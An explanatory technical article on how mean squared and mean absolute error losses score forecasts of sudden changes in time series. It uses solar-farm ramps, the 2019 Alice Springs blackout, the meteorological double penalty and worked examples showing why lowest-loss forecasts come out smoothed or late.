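# Why pointwise training losses can reward forecasts that miss sudden changes

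## Forecasts, sudden changes and losses that score each step separately

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as the output of a power station minute by minute. Time series forecasting estimates the future values of a series from its past ones. Many current forecasting models are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to reduce the value of a loss, a formula that turns the gap between forecast and outcome into one number. The usual losses measure the gap at each future time step separately and then average the results. When a series jumps, a forecast that misses the jump may score nearly the same as one that predicts it a few minutes late, even though only the second forecast gives any warning.

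### What a grid operator needs to know

Alice Springs, a town in Australia's Northern Territory (NT), has its own small power system. On 13 October 2019 its Uterne solar farm, which can produce about 4 MW, was generating a fairly steady 3.3 MW until a cloud passed over at 1:43 pm. The farm's output became erratic and fell as low as 0.5 MW, and output from the town's rooftop panels fell too. At 2:18 pm the whole system blacked out, leaving about 12,000 customers without power for between half an hour and ten hours, according to *Is there a cloud over NT’s energy transition?*, a summary of the official inquiry by the Australian Energy Council, an industry body.

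The inquiry's engineering consultants, Entura, did not regard the cloud as the root cause, because power systems have to survive clouds and this one would have if its battery, generator controls and load-shedding scheme had worked as expected. A better forecast alone might not have kept the system running. But Entura also found that the people managing it had not foreseen the drop and had too little spinning reserve (spare capacity on generators already running). The NT Utilities Commission's *Progress Report* (2022) lists a plan for better solar forecasting among the inquiry's recommendations, and adds that whoever maintains the spinning reserve should hold the forecast data. The control room has since gained a power demand forecast that updates every five minutes, which the Northern Territory Government's *Alice Springs Power System Demand Forecast now Live* presents as the answer to that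 recommendation.

An operator in that control room at 1:30 pm would want to know whether solar output is about to fall, roughly when, how far, and whether it will recover. With that information, they can start another engine or hold the battery in reserve. They have no direct use for the average error over the next sixty minutes. Wang and You (2026), in *Ultra-Short-Term Photovoltaic Ramp Forecasting via Physics-Guided Generative Sky Video Prediction*, accordingly grade forecasts of rapid changes in solar output, or ramps, on whether the model detects the ramp, when it starts and ends, and how large it is. Precision to the minute matters less. *FarSky* (2026), a paper on solar forecasting within the hour, allows a timing error of three minutes either way, on the grounds that the main purpose of ramp forecasts is to predict that a ramp will occur.

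### How a model learns to forecast

The developer cuts the historical record into many examples. Each one pairs a stretch of past values with the values that followed, and those following values make up the forecast window; its length is the horizon, H. Le Guen and Thome (2019), in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models*, for instance, trained networks to predict 24 hours of road traffic from the previous 168. The model takes in the past values and puts out H forecasts, and the loss compares them with what happened. The training program then calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to more examples. For a model that predicts the whole window, the formulation of Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*,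 comes to this search:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} L\big(y_{t+h},\, \hat{y}_{t+h}(w)\big)$$

Here w is the parameters, T the number of examples, y the outcome, ŷ the forecast and L the error at a single step. Only L and the averaging can make this formula score one kind of forecast better than another.

Recursive models forecast the window one step at a time. A recursive model learns to predict only the next value; to look further ahead, it treats its own prediction as an observation and predicts again. Its errors can build up, as *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) explains for a series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the one before, plus noise. Suppose the true fraction is 0.9 and the model has learned 0.95. Starting from 100, the forecast is 5 too high after one step and about 25 too high after ten.

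The alternative is a network that outputs all H values at once, so that no forecast depends on an earlier one. Some authors call this "direct" forecasting, while others reserve that term for using a separate model at each step. *Quadratic Direct Forecast for Training Multi-Step Time-Series Forecast Models* (2025) describes predicting the whole window at once as the predominant approach in recent work. Recursion still uses data more efficiently when the one-step model is correct. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026), whose data include case counts of the disease amebiasis, reports that recursion beat a direct version at every horizon in development experiments.

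The choice between recursive and whole-window training makes less difference to the loss than one might expect. Recursive training scores only the next step. Whole-window training scores H steps, but the standard version treats them as separate targets. As *CoRe* (2026) points out, this gives the model little explicit guidance on how the future values depend on one another.

### Mean squared error and mean absolute error

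A loss that compares forecast and outcome at each time step separately, and then adds or averages the results, is a pointwise loss. Two of them dominate the field. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences, and mean absolute error (MAE) averages the differences without their signs:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\hat{y}_h - y_h)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|\hat{y}_h - y_h|$$

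Take a four-minute forecast for a small solar farm, in megawatts:

| Minute | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | | | | **1.25** | **0.75** |

The miss in minute 4 accounts for four fifths of the MSE but only two thirds of the MAE, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. Neither average depends on the time order of the four rows. The forecast of 2 MW for minute 2 would have been exactly right for minute 3, but that doesn't lower either average.

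### Why these two became the default

Both are simple to compute and have no settings to choose. Both also suit training, which depends on small changes in the parameters producing small changes in the loss. Measures closer to the operator's concerns often lack this property. Wang and You score ramp detection by dividing the number of correctly predicted ramps by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, and they count a change as a ramp only if it reaches 20% of the plant's capacity. If output is going to drop by 40% of capacity and the model forecasts a drop of 12%, changing the forecast to 12.1% lowers the squared error slightly. The detection score stays the same because 12.1% is still below the threshold, so training cannot use the score to detect the improvement. Le Guen and Thome say such measures cannot serve directly as losses because they lack a usable slope.

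MSE also has a statistical justification under certain conditions. If forecast errors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the best-fitting parameters minimise a weighted combination of squared errors and products of errors at different steps. This reduces to plain MSE when errors at different steps are uncorrelated and equally variable. *Quadratic Direct Forecast* tested this assumption on a standard electricity dataset with a 96-step window and found that it failed. More than 61% of the partial correlations between future steps exceeded 0.1, and the variances differed considerably from step to step. The assumption is still used because the right weights are hard to estimate when each stretch of history usually comes with only one future.

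Using a standard test protocol also lets researchers compare their results with published ones. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, trace the standard long-horizon protocol to Informer, a neural network whose developers tested it on a few public datasets, including electricity-transformer and weather records. Under this protocol, a model forecasts 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead, and its developers report MSE and MAE averaged over all the test windows. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) copies its rivals' results from their published tables wherever the input length and horizons match.

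It averages errors over windows, steps and variables together, so a brief event has very little weight. In a 720-step window with seven variables, a sudden change that affects one variable for five steps accounts for 5 of the 5,040 errors.

Le Guen and Thome wrote in 2019 that the huge majority of methods trained on MSE or a close variant, and recent papers suggest that little has changed. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) uses MSE and MAE for its 13 long-term datasets because most earlier work did. *Phys-JEPA* (2026) calls them the standard metrics for its baseline models, and *PESD-TSF* (2026) keeps them while increasing the model's input to 720 past steps, where 96 is common. Even *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025), a paper about the bias of pointwise losses, reports its results as MSE and MAE at the four usual horizons.

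A live benchmark, *Impermanent* (2026), departs from the pair. It collects forecasts before the outcomes exist and scores them with a rescaled absolute error and a measure for probability forecasts. Both still score each step separately and average the results, so the benchmark changes how each step is scored but remains pointwise.

### Regime changes, spikes and noise

A regime change is an abrupt, lasting shift in the level or behaviour of a series. A bank of cloud that settles over a solar farm for the afternoon causes one, and so does broken cloud that makes steady output erratic, as at Uterne after 1:43 pm. A spike is a brief change, such as when a small cloud crosses the sun and output returns to its previous level two minutes later. Noise is the remaining small, irregular movement that nobody can usefully predict or act on.

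In practice, people separate these with thresholds. When Wang and You trace a ramp, they ignore minute-to-minute reversals of up to 5% of capacity and require a total change of at least 20% of capacity. For a 4 MW plant, those thresholds are 0.2 MW and 0.8 MW. A ramp defined this way may be the start of a regime change or of a spike, and the first low reading isn't enough to tell which.

Missing an abrupt movement is sometimes acceptable. Some models treat sudden deviations as anomalies and deliberately smooth them out. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, who want benchmarks to report more than average error, argue that the smoothed forecast is better for some purposes. Someone planning next year's generating capacity can ignore a two-minute cloud but a control room can't, even though the forecast's pointwise error is the same for both.

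Abrupt changes are also rare. *Hybrid Semantic Context-Enhanced Ensemble Learning for Wind Power Ramp-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that ramps make up only a small part of a wind farm's operating record, so it measures accuracy on ramps separately as well as over the whole test set.

### The loss as a stand-in

The goal of a forecasting system is the outcome its users want, such as a correct warning or a low operating cost. A proxy objective is the quantity that developers train the system on because the goal is hard to measure or optimise. In Alice Springs the goal was to keep the power on without paying for idle engines. No training program can calculate how a blackout depends on one parameter of a neural network, so developers train the network on MSE instead.

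Researchers can test a model with a measure closer to the goal. Wang and You take each 16-minute window, find the largest amount by which the forecast exceeded actual output at any minute, and calculate the reserve needed to cover that shortfall in 95% of windows. The reserve was 45.3% of the plant's rated capacity with a persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value, and 29.8% with their own model. One large overestimate can determine a window's shortfall, even if the forecast is accurate for the other 15 minutes. They acknowledge that this measure is still a stand-in, since it does not establish what a real grid would save.

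Average error can be a good proxy for how well a forecast captures sudden changes. On Wang and You's data, their model had the lowest average error of the usable models they tested and was also the best at detecting ramps. However, they had added terms for slopes and ramps to the training loss, so the result is little evidence about MSE alone. *ECLIPSE* (Paletta, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes solar forecasting networks that score well on squared error because they avoid the largest misses, yet respond to a cloud only once it has arrived. Le Guen and Thome illustrate their case with three forecasts of a sudden drop that have similar MSE, although one never shows the drop. Under what conditions does lowering the loss fail to improve the qualities that users want in a forecast?

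## How squared error scores a missed, late or weakened change

Of the three forecasts in Le Guen and Thome's figure, one misses the drop, one shows the full drop slightly late, and one shows it on time but at slightly the wrong size. Only the last two would warn a grid operator that output is about to fall, yet all three have similar MSE. Le Guen and Thome use the figure to argue for DILATE, a loss that scores shape and timing separately. Simple arithmetic gives the delay at which a warning scores no better than a vague forecast.

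### A drop halfway through the window

Take a window of 20 steps, the length Le Guen and Thome chose for their own artificial data. The series stays at 1 for the first ten steps and at 0 for the last ten. Six forecasts of it score as follows:

| Forecast | Size of the errors | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| No change: 1 throughout | 1 at ten steps | 0.500 |
| Flat line at 0.5 | 0.5 at all twenty steps | 0.250 |
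| Full drop, five steps late | 1 at five steps | 0.250 |
| 29% of the drop, on time | 0.71 at ten steps | 0.252 |
| Full drop, two steps late | 1 at two steps | 0.100 |
| Straight slope from 0.975 to 0.025 | between 0.025 and 0.475 at all twenty steps | 0.083 |

Three very different forecasts score about 0.25. The flat line shows no drop, the late forecast shows the full drop but too late, and the weak forecast shows a drop at the right time but less than a third of the actual size.

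The last two rows are more troubling because the slope scores better than a drop of the right size that comes two steps late. The slope falls by 0.05 at every step, so step 11 looks no different from step 3. But its errors never exceed 0.475, which squares to about 0.23, less than a quarter of the penalty for an error of 1.

The forecast of no change has an MSE of 0.500, twice that of the forecast that places the drop five steps late, so MSE does distinguish missing the drop from forecasting it moderately late. The flat line and the slope have lower errors than the forecast of no change because they are closer to the new level for part of the window, even though neither shows when the change comes.

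### The price of delay and the price of weakness

Suppose a series moves by an amount A and stays at its new level. A forecast that makes the full move d steps late is wrong by A for d steps and exact everywhere else, so

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{late}} = \frac{dA^2}{H}$$

A forecast that moves at the right time, but only by a fraction c of the true amount, is wrong by (1 − c)A at each of the n steps left in the window:

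$$\text{MSE}_{\text{weak}} = (1-c)^2A^2\cdot\frac{n}{H}$$

The last factor is the share of the window that follows the change. Both formulas contain A², so the size of the drop does not affect which forecast scores better.

A late drop and a weakened drop add the same squared error when d = (1 − c)²n. With ten steps left after the change, forecasting a drop at half its true size adds as much error as forecasting the full drop two and a half steps late, and forecasting it at 90% of its true size adds as much as a delay of a tenth of a step. Squared error therefore penalizes modest amplitude errors very lightly. The equivalent delay also depends on the window. If the change comes halfway through a 720-step window, a half-sized drop adds as much error as the full drop 90 steps late.

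When the change falls in the middle of the window, a forecast that slopes straight across the whole window has a mean squared error of about A²/12, whatever the window's length. A forecast that puts a sharp drop d steps late has an error of dA²/H, which gets smaller as the window gets longer. The slope therefore has the lower error once the delay exceeds one twelfth of the window. This threshold is five minutes in an hour-long forecast with one value per minute, and 60 steps in a 720-step window.

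### The same forecasts under absolute error

The MAE is dA/H for the late drop and (1 − c)A times the share of steps after the change for the weakened one. To make the two losses comparable, the table also shows how many steps late a full drop would have to be to get each score.

| Forecast | MSE as steps of delay | MAE | MAE as steps of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 0.500 | 10 |
| Flat line at 0.5 | 5 | 0.500 | 10 |
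| Full drop, five steps late | 5 | 0.250 | 5 |
| 29% of the drop, on time | 5 | 0.355 | 7.1 |
| Full drop, two steps late | 2 | 0.100 | 2 |
| Straight slope | 1.7 | 0.250 | 5 |

This is an improvement because the drop two steps late now scores better than the slope, and the flat line loses its advantage. But the slope still ties with the drop five steps late and scores better than any later drop. Its error is A/4, which equals the error of a drop delayed by a quarter of the window, or 15 minutes in an hour-long forecast. Under MAE, unlike MSE, every flat line between 0 and 1 scores 0.500, so moving a flat forecast halfway towards the new level does not improve its score.

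### Spikes and the double penalty

When a change is brief, forecasting it late can produce a larger squared error than leaving it out. Suppose a series rises by A for w steps and then returns to its old level. A forecast that omits the spike is wrong by A at w steps, for a total squared error of wA². A forecast with the right spike d steps late is wrong by A at the d steps before its spike starts and at the d steps after the real one ends, for a total of 2dA². This total reaches its maximum of 2wA² when d equals w, because the two spikes no longer overlap.

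Leaving the spike out therefore scores better when d exceeds w/2. For a cloud that covers a solar farm for four minutes, a forecast one minute out has a total squared error of 2A², compared with 4A² for a forecast that omits the cloud. The two tie at two minutes out, and at three minutes the displaced forecast's total rises to 6A². The threshold is the same under MAE, because every error has the same size, and over a longer window, because both totals are divided by the same H. *FarSky* allows ramp warnings to be three minutes out, but under either loss, a forecast that places a dip in output three minutes out scores worse than one without it if the dip lasts less than six minutes.

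Meteorologists call this the double penalty. They encountered it in spatial forecasts before anyone wrote about it for household electricity meters. A survey of verification methods hosted by the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) cites a 1983 paper by Anthes as an early discussion of how to check high-resolution forecasts. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) attributes the unrealistically smooth output of models trained on MSE to the double penalty. It cites Hoffman and colleagues (1995) and Ebert and colleagues (2013) for the general understanding of the effect.

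In *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, a note from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, Goeber and Wilson consider two neighbouring areas of equal size, with rain of amplitude 1 in one of them. A detailed model that forecasts the right amount in the wrong area has a root mean squared error (the square root of MSE) of 1. A forecast of no rain scores 0.71, and a coarse model that spreads the rain evenly, with 0.5 in each area, scores 0.5, the best of the three. If the detailed forecast overlaps part of the real rain, it needs an overlap of more than half to beat the dry forecast and more than three quarters to beat the even spread. For a spike of width w, this means the forecast beats the even spread only if it misplaces the spike by less than w/4.

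*Verifying high-resolution forecasts* (Haiden and Lledó, 2023), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the same account and applies it to errors in time as well as space. A forecast feature that entirely misses its true position has twice the absolute error of forecasting no feature. LMU Munich's *Forecast Verification* adds that the displaced feature scores worse than a pure false alarm because it counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

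Counting hits and misses does not solve the problem if the count is still made cell by cell. Goeber and Wilson take nine grid boxes with heavy rain in one of them. The detailed forecast puts the rain in the box next door, so it has no hits, one miss and one false alarm. The smooth forecast spreads light rain over four boxes, including the right one, so at a threshold of 1 mm it has one hit and three false alarms. On a standard score that corrects for lucky hits, the detailed forecast gets −0.06 and the smooth one 0.16. At a threshold of 4 mm, none of the smooth forecast's rain counts and it scores 0, which is still higher than the detailed forecast's score. Goeber and Wilson also point out that the detailed model can produce heavy rain and may place it correctly next time, whereas the smooth one may never produce any.

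Weather services now often compare the forecast and observed fractions of wet grid points in a neighbourhood, which tolerates small displacements. This reduces the problem but does not always remove it. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026) finds that two such scores still favour forecasts that are too uniform.

### Peaks in household electricity use

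Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy consumption*, applied the idea of the double penalty to time series. They wanted forecasts for scheduling a battery's charging and discharging, for which a peak at roughly the right time is much better than no peak. Their artificial example has one peak in 20 steps. They raised errors to the fourth power to give missed peaks more weight, and report that other powers led to similar results. A flat line at the average had an error of 0.82, a peak near the right time 0.99 and a peak far from it 1.00. The two misplaced peaks have almost the same error because moving a peak further away adds no error once it no longer overlaps the real one.

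They then used half-hourly meter readings from 600 British homes. The simplest forecast was a flat line at the previous week's average. A second copied the same day of the previous week, and a third averaged past weeks after lining up their peaks. The flat line did at least as well as the copied day in 495 homes, and at least as well as the aligned average in 240. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes a peak forecast half an hour early. With half-hourly readings, that error is enough to incur the full double penalty if the peak lasts for a single reading.

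When Haben and colleagues allowed each forecast value to move by up to 90 minutes before scoring it, the flat line still scored better in only 225 and 32 homes. Some of this improvement is automatic, because moving values can only lower a forecast's error and does nothing for a flat line. In the most volatile of three homes they studied closely, the best-matching moves looked much like random ones. The result is good evidence that pointwise scores can hide well-forecast peaks, but the number of homes where this happened is probably smaller than the raw difference.

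Squared error is sometimes right to favor a flat forecast. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives an example in which a peak of height 5 falls on a random step in each window, like a daily shower at an unpredictable hour. It calls it counterintuitive that a flat forecast beats one that always puts the peak at the same step, since the latter at least includes a peak. With three steps, leaving the peak out adds 25 to the total squared error. Always guessing the same step adds 50 whenever the guess is wrong, which happens two times in three, for an average of about 33. But that guess carries no information about when the peak will come, so it doesn't help someone who needs to know the hour. The objection to squared error is much stronger when the forecast peak is only slightly mistimed, as in Haben and colleagues' example.

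Real forecasts also tend to have several errors at once. *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*, an abstract by researchers at ECMWF and the University of Ljubljana, notes that location errors in rain forecasts never occur alone and usually come with intensity errors. Their contributions to squared error do not simply add up. In the earlier example, forecasting the four-minute cloud two minutes late gives a total squared error of 4A². If the forecast also shows only half the true dip, the total falls to 3A², so the second error improves the score.

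### Reordering the steps

Each of these results follows from the fact that a pointwise loss adds up errors without regard to where they occur. Write e for the error at each step and let σ be any reordering of the steps. Then

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_{\sigma(h)}^2 = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h^2$$

because both sides add the same numbers. Shuffling the forecast and the outcome in the same way turns a clean drop into a jumble, and the loss stays the same. The same holds for MAE and for any other loss that averages errors step by step.

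Wang and Bovik (2009) point out in *Mean Squared Error* that anyone who uses MSE to judge a signal implicitly assumes that the order of its samples doesn't matter. When they rearrange the pixels of a photograph and a noisy copy in the same way, the MSE between the two stays the same, but the copy looks much noisier than before. They say users also assume that the sign of an error doesn't matter. A late forecast of a drop in solar output is too high and an early one is too low, but MSE scores two minutes late the same as two minutes early. Haben and colleagues would rather give a larger penalty to a forecast that puts a peak too late, because the battery has to be full before the peak arrives.

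Moving only the errors to different steps also leaves the MSE unchanged. The forecast that places the drop five steps late is wrong by 1 at steps 11 to 15. A forecast that is right everywhere except at steps 2, 7, 12, 15 and 19, where it jumps to the wrong level and back, has the same MSE of 0.250. The first forecast gives a late warning, while the second gives two false alarms before the drop and briefly returns to the old level three times after it.

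Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*. A limit on average loss caps the total loss across all windows but doesn't restrict where the errors fall. If the models are flexible enough, two with nearly equal MSE can differ at a single step by an amount that grows with the square root of the window's length.

They also measured how much trained models with similar errors differ in practice. On 11 datasets they trained networks of 19 designs and kept every model whose validation error was within 5% of the best. In one forecast of electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of the 332 remaining models put the peak on the same evening and 167 put it on the following morning. Averaged over the datasets, at least one model predicted a rise while another predicted a fall at 80% of the forecast steps. This average is weaker evidence of disagreement than the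 Queensland split, because a single dissenting model among hundreds is enough and even a tiny movement counts. At a typical step, only 20% of the models went against the majority.

A model trained on MSE alone will reproduce a sudden drop if it can predict each step accurately, because the loss is zero only when every value is right, and then the order is right too. *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* concludes that a model cannot systematically recover any structure in time that the loss does not reward, which is too strong as a statement about all forecasts. When errors remain, MSE does not depend on their order, so the problem grows with the size of those errors.

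### Ties and reversals

Squared error can give unlike forecasts nearly the same score, and it can also rank a worse forecast above a better one. Wang and Bovik show both faults with a portrait of Einstein. Six altered versions, including blurred, noisy and brightened ones, had MSEs between 306 and 313, although the brightened picture looks fine and others look badly damaged. Shifting the picture slightly to one side is hardly noticeable, but it gave an MSE of about 870, nearly three times that of the blurred version. In *Patch-wise Structural Loss for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), Kudrat, Xie and colleagues show the first fault in time series. Their three forecasts have similar MSE, but one has the wrong pattern, one fluctuates by the wrong amount and one is at the wrong level.

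When two forecasts tie on MSE, training on MSE favours neither, so chance details of the data, the design or the starting parameters can determine which one a model produces. After training, a developer can easily compare how well models with almost the same MSE detect ramps and choose the best.

A reversal is worse because reducing the loss can make the forecast less useful. Replacing a sharp drop that is forecast two steps late with a slope lowers the MSE from 0.100 to 0.083, and deleting a misplaced spike halves the error. Choosing the model with the lowest loss then favors forecasts that blur or omit sudden changes. Switching from MSE to MAE helps with some drops, as the slope's lower ranking shows, but doesn't help with a full-sized spike in the wrong place.

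In the 20-step example, the correct forecast, a full drop at step 11, scores zero, which is better than any other forecast. The slope and the flat line beat only forecasts that get the drop's time or size wrong. If a model could predict both correctly, blurring the drop would only increase its error. A model can rarely make such a prediction while a cloud is still some way from a solar farm.

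## The lowest-loss forecast when the time of a change is uncertain

When a cloud bank is approaching a solar farm, a forecaster may know that output will fall but not when. Several futures fit the same observations, but the model has to give a single forecast. The forecast with the lowest expected loss depends on the probabilities of those futures and on the loss function. Under squared error, it is the conditional mean, the average of the outcomes still possible, weighted by probability. Under absolute error, it is the conditional median, the value that the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall below.

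### Why squared error gives the mean and absolute error the median

Let Y be the outcome at one future step, μ its mean given everything known at the time of the forecast, and x the forecast. Write Y − x as (Y − μ) + (μ − x) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because Y − μ does, which leaves

$$E\big[(Y-x)^2\big] = E\big[(Y-\mu)^2\big] + (\mu-x)^2$$

The variance, E[(Y − μ)²], is the same for every forecast. The remaining term, (x − μ)², is zero only when x = μ, so the mean has the lowest expected squared error.

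For absolute error, consider raising x by a tiny amount δ. The error grows by δ if the outcome is at or below x and shrinks by δ if it is above, so the expected change is

$$\delta\,\big[P(Y\le x)-P(Y>x)\big]$$

Raising the forecast lowers the expected absolute error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the forecast than below it. The expected error is therefore lowest at the median, where the two are equally likely.

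A pointwise loss adds up one term per time step, and the forecast for a step affects only that step's term. The lowest-loss forecast for a whole window is therefore the mean or median at each step, taken separately. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that the line through these values is smoother than any real path, and that this smoothness is "mathematically correct, not an artifact".

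The AutoGluon software library's guide, *Forecasting Time Series*, likewise recommends MSE for estimating the mean and MAE for estimating the median.

### A certain drop at an uncertain time

Suppose a solar farm's output is now 1 and will certainly fall to 0 and stay there, at one of the next seven steps, all equally likely. The chance that the drop has happened by step k is k/7, so the mean output at step k is 1 − k/7. The forecast with the lowest MSE is a straight ramp from 6/7 at the first step to 0 at the last. Its expected squared error at each step is the variance of an outcome that is either 0 or 1, and the total is

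$$\sum_{k=1}^{7}\frac{k}{7}\Big(1-\frac{k}{7}\Big)=\frac{8}{7}$$

Other forecasts of the same drop have these expected errors, summed over the seven steps:

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 8/7 | 16/7 |
| Full drop at step 4 | 12/7 | 12/7 |
| Path drawn at random from the true distribution | 16/7 | 16/7 |
| No drop | 4 | 4 |

A forecast of a full drop at step 4 is wrong by 1 at every step between the forecast time and the real time, which are 12/7 steps apart on average. The random path also makes a full drop, but at a randomly chosen one of the seven times. That time and the real time are 16/7 steps apart on average, so the random path has twice the ramp's error. This doubling holds for any distribution, because the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance.

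A simulator that reproduced cloud behaviour perfectly would therefore have twice the squared error of the ramp, even though output in this example can never follow a ramp. Training on MSE moves a model away from realistic paths whenever the timing is uncertain, and more data will change this only if it narrows down when the drop happens.

Forecasting the full drop at step 4 gives the lowest expected absolute error. The chance that output has already fallen rises from 3/7 at step 3 to 4/7 at step 4, so the median switches from 1 to 0 there. The ramp does no better than a random path. Minimizing MAE therefore produces a sharp forecast, but one that looks too certain, since the drop has only a 1/7 chance of happening at step 4.

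MAE loses this advantage when the change is brief. Suppose a small cloud is certain to cut output from 1 to 0 for exactly one of the seven steps, and each step is equally likely. The chance of a dip at any given step is then 1/7, so the mean is 6/7 at every step. The median, which has the lowest expected MAE, is 1 at every step and omits the dip even though the forecaster knows it is coming.

### A change that may never come

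Suppose instead that the time of the drop is known, but there is only a 30% chance that output falls from 1 to 0. After that time, the mean is 0.7 and the median is 1. A model trained on MSE should therefore forecast 0.7, which is 30% of the drop, and one trained on MAE should forecast 1, which is no drop. At each step after the possible drop, forecasts of 0.7, 1 and 0 have expected squared errors of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.70, and expected absolute errors of 0.42, 0.30 and 0.70.

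The median stays at 1 until the chance that the drop has already happened exceeds one half. This makes the forecast late when the time of the drop is also uncertain. For example, if a drop has a 60% chance of happening, spread evenly over the seven steps, the chance that it has already happened first exceeds one half at step 6. The forecast with the lowest MAE therefore puts the drop at step 6, although it is equally likely at each of the seven steps.

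Retail sales show the same pattern. If an item sells ten units on three days in ten and none on the others, with no way to tell which days, the median is 0 and the mean is 3, which never matches a single day's sales. *Beyond Model Ranking* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the retailer JD.com, compared 13 losses on more than 60,000 retail series. Losses that target the mean gave forecasts that were too high in periods without sales, and losses that target the median missed bursts. The study separates this bias into a part due to training and a minimum that depends only on which statistic the loss targets, and that would remain even if the model captured every pattern in time.

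A developer might respond by giving errors during drops more weight. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, works out what such weighting does. If squared error is multiplied by a weight w(Y) that depends on the outcome, the best forecast becomes

$$x=\frac{E[Y\,w(Y)]}{E[w(Y)]}$$

With triple weight on the drop, the best forecast in the 30% example is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.44. The forecast falls by 56% of the full drop, as it would under unweighted MSE if the drop were 56% likely. It gives a stronger warning because it overstates the risk. If the time of the drop is also uncertain, the best forecast is still a ramp.

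### Forecasts that vary less than the outcome

Uncertainty also reduces the overall size of a forecast's movements. Hydrologists, who tune models of river flow on MSE, have worked this out in detail. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, split the error into three parts:

$$\text{MSE}=(\mu_f-\mu_y)^2+(\sigma_f-\sigma_y)^2+2\sigma_f\sigma_y(1-r)$$

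Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast (f) and the outcome (y), and r is the correlation between them. The three parts are the error in the average level, the error in the amount of variation, and a part that reflects timing and shape.

Stretching or shrinking a forecast's movements around its average does not change r. With r fixed, setting the slope of the MSE with respect to σ_f to zero gives

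$$2\sigma_f-2r\sigma_y=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma_f=r\,\sigma_y$$

The forecast with the lowest mean squared error (MSE) varies r times as much as the outcome, where r is the correlation between the two. If the correlation is 0.8, the forecast's movements should be 80% of the real size. When the averages match and the outcome has variance σ_y², this forecast has an MSE of σ_y²(1 − r²), while a forecast that varies as much as the outcome has an MSE of 2σ_y²(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, the second forecast has an MSE of σ_y², the same as a flat line at the average. At lower positive correlations, it does worse than the flat line, even though it contains some information about when the series moves.

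Gupta and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice by tuning a rainfall and runoff model for 49 river basins in Austria. They tuned six parameters per basin on five years of daily flows, once with a rescaled MSE called the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) and once with a score that has separate penalties for correlation, variation and average level. The correlations were almost identical, but the variation in modeled flow was within 10% of the observed variation in only 18% of the basins with NSE, and in all of them with the other score. On three later years, flows from the models tuned on NSE still varied too little. With the other score, the variation remained about right at the median, although individual basins were further off than before.

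In the Zaya River basin, fitting the model to a different score raised the correlation from 0.714 to 0.733, increased the variation from 87% to 103% of its true value and brought the average flow closer to its true value. All three components improved, yet NSE fell from 0.484 to 0.452, because the best variation under MSE was about 73% of the true value. The increase in variation therefore lowered NSE by more than the better correlation raised it. The same decomposition can be used to test whether a model has shrunk its forecasts.

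These simulations were driven by measured rain, so uncertainty about future weather did not cause the shrinkage. Imperfect correlation from any cause is enough to produce it.

The bias in the shrunken forecast depends on whether days are grouped by simulated or observed flow. Gupta and colleagues compared the two for the Pitten River, using a model tuned on NSE. Among days with a given simulated flow, the observed flow averaged close to that value, with a slope of 0.96, so a simulated flow of 8 m³/s is a nearly unbiased estimate of what the river usually does. Among days with a given observed flow, the simulated flow rose by only 0.77 for each unit of observed flow. This second slope is the relevant one for the paper's question, "If a flood occurs, can we forecast it?", and it shows that the model underestimates floods. Tuning on the alternative score reduces the underestimate but does not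 remove it.

### Forecasts that follow the data one step late

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable change that averages zero:

$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

In a random walk, every future change averages zero, so the mean of every future value is the latest observation, y_t. The persistence forecast is therefore the best forecast under MSE at any horizon. On a chart of one-step forecasts and outcomes, the forecast curve is the data shifted one step to the right, so each jump appears in the forecast one step late. For forecasts made five steps ahead, the delay is five steps. Even a flawless model appears to react to changes only after they happen, because the available information isn't enough to predict them.

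Most series lie between a random walk and one that returns quickly to its average. If each deviation from the average is 0.9 times the one before, plus noise, the best forecast of the deviation ten steps ahead is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the current one. The correlation between this forecast and the outcome is also about 0.35, in line with Gupta and colleagues' result. The forecast moves late and too little, but it still has the lowest squared error possible using only past values.

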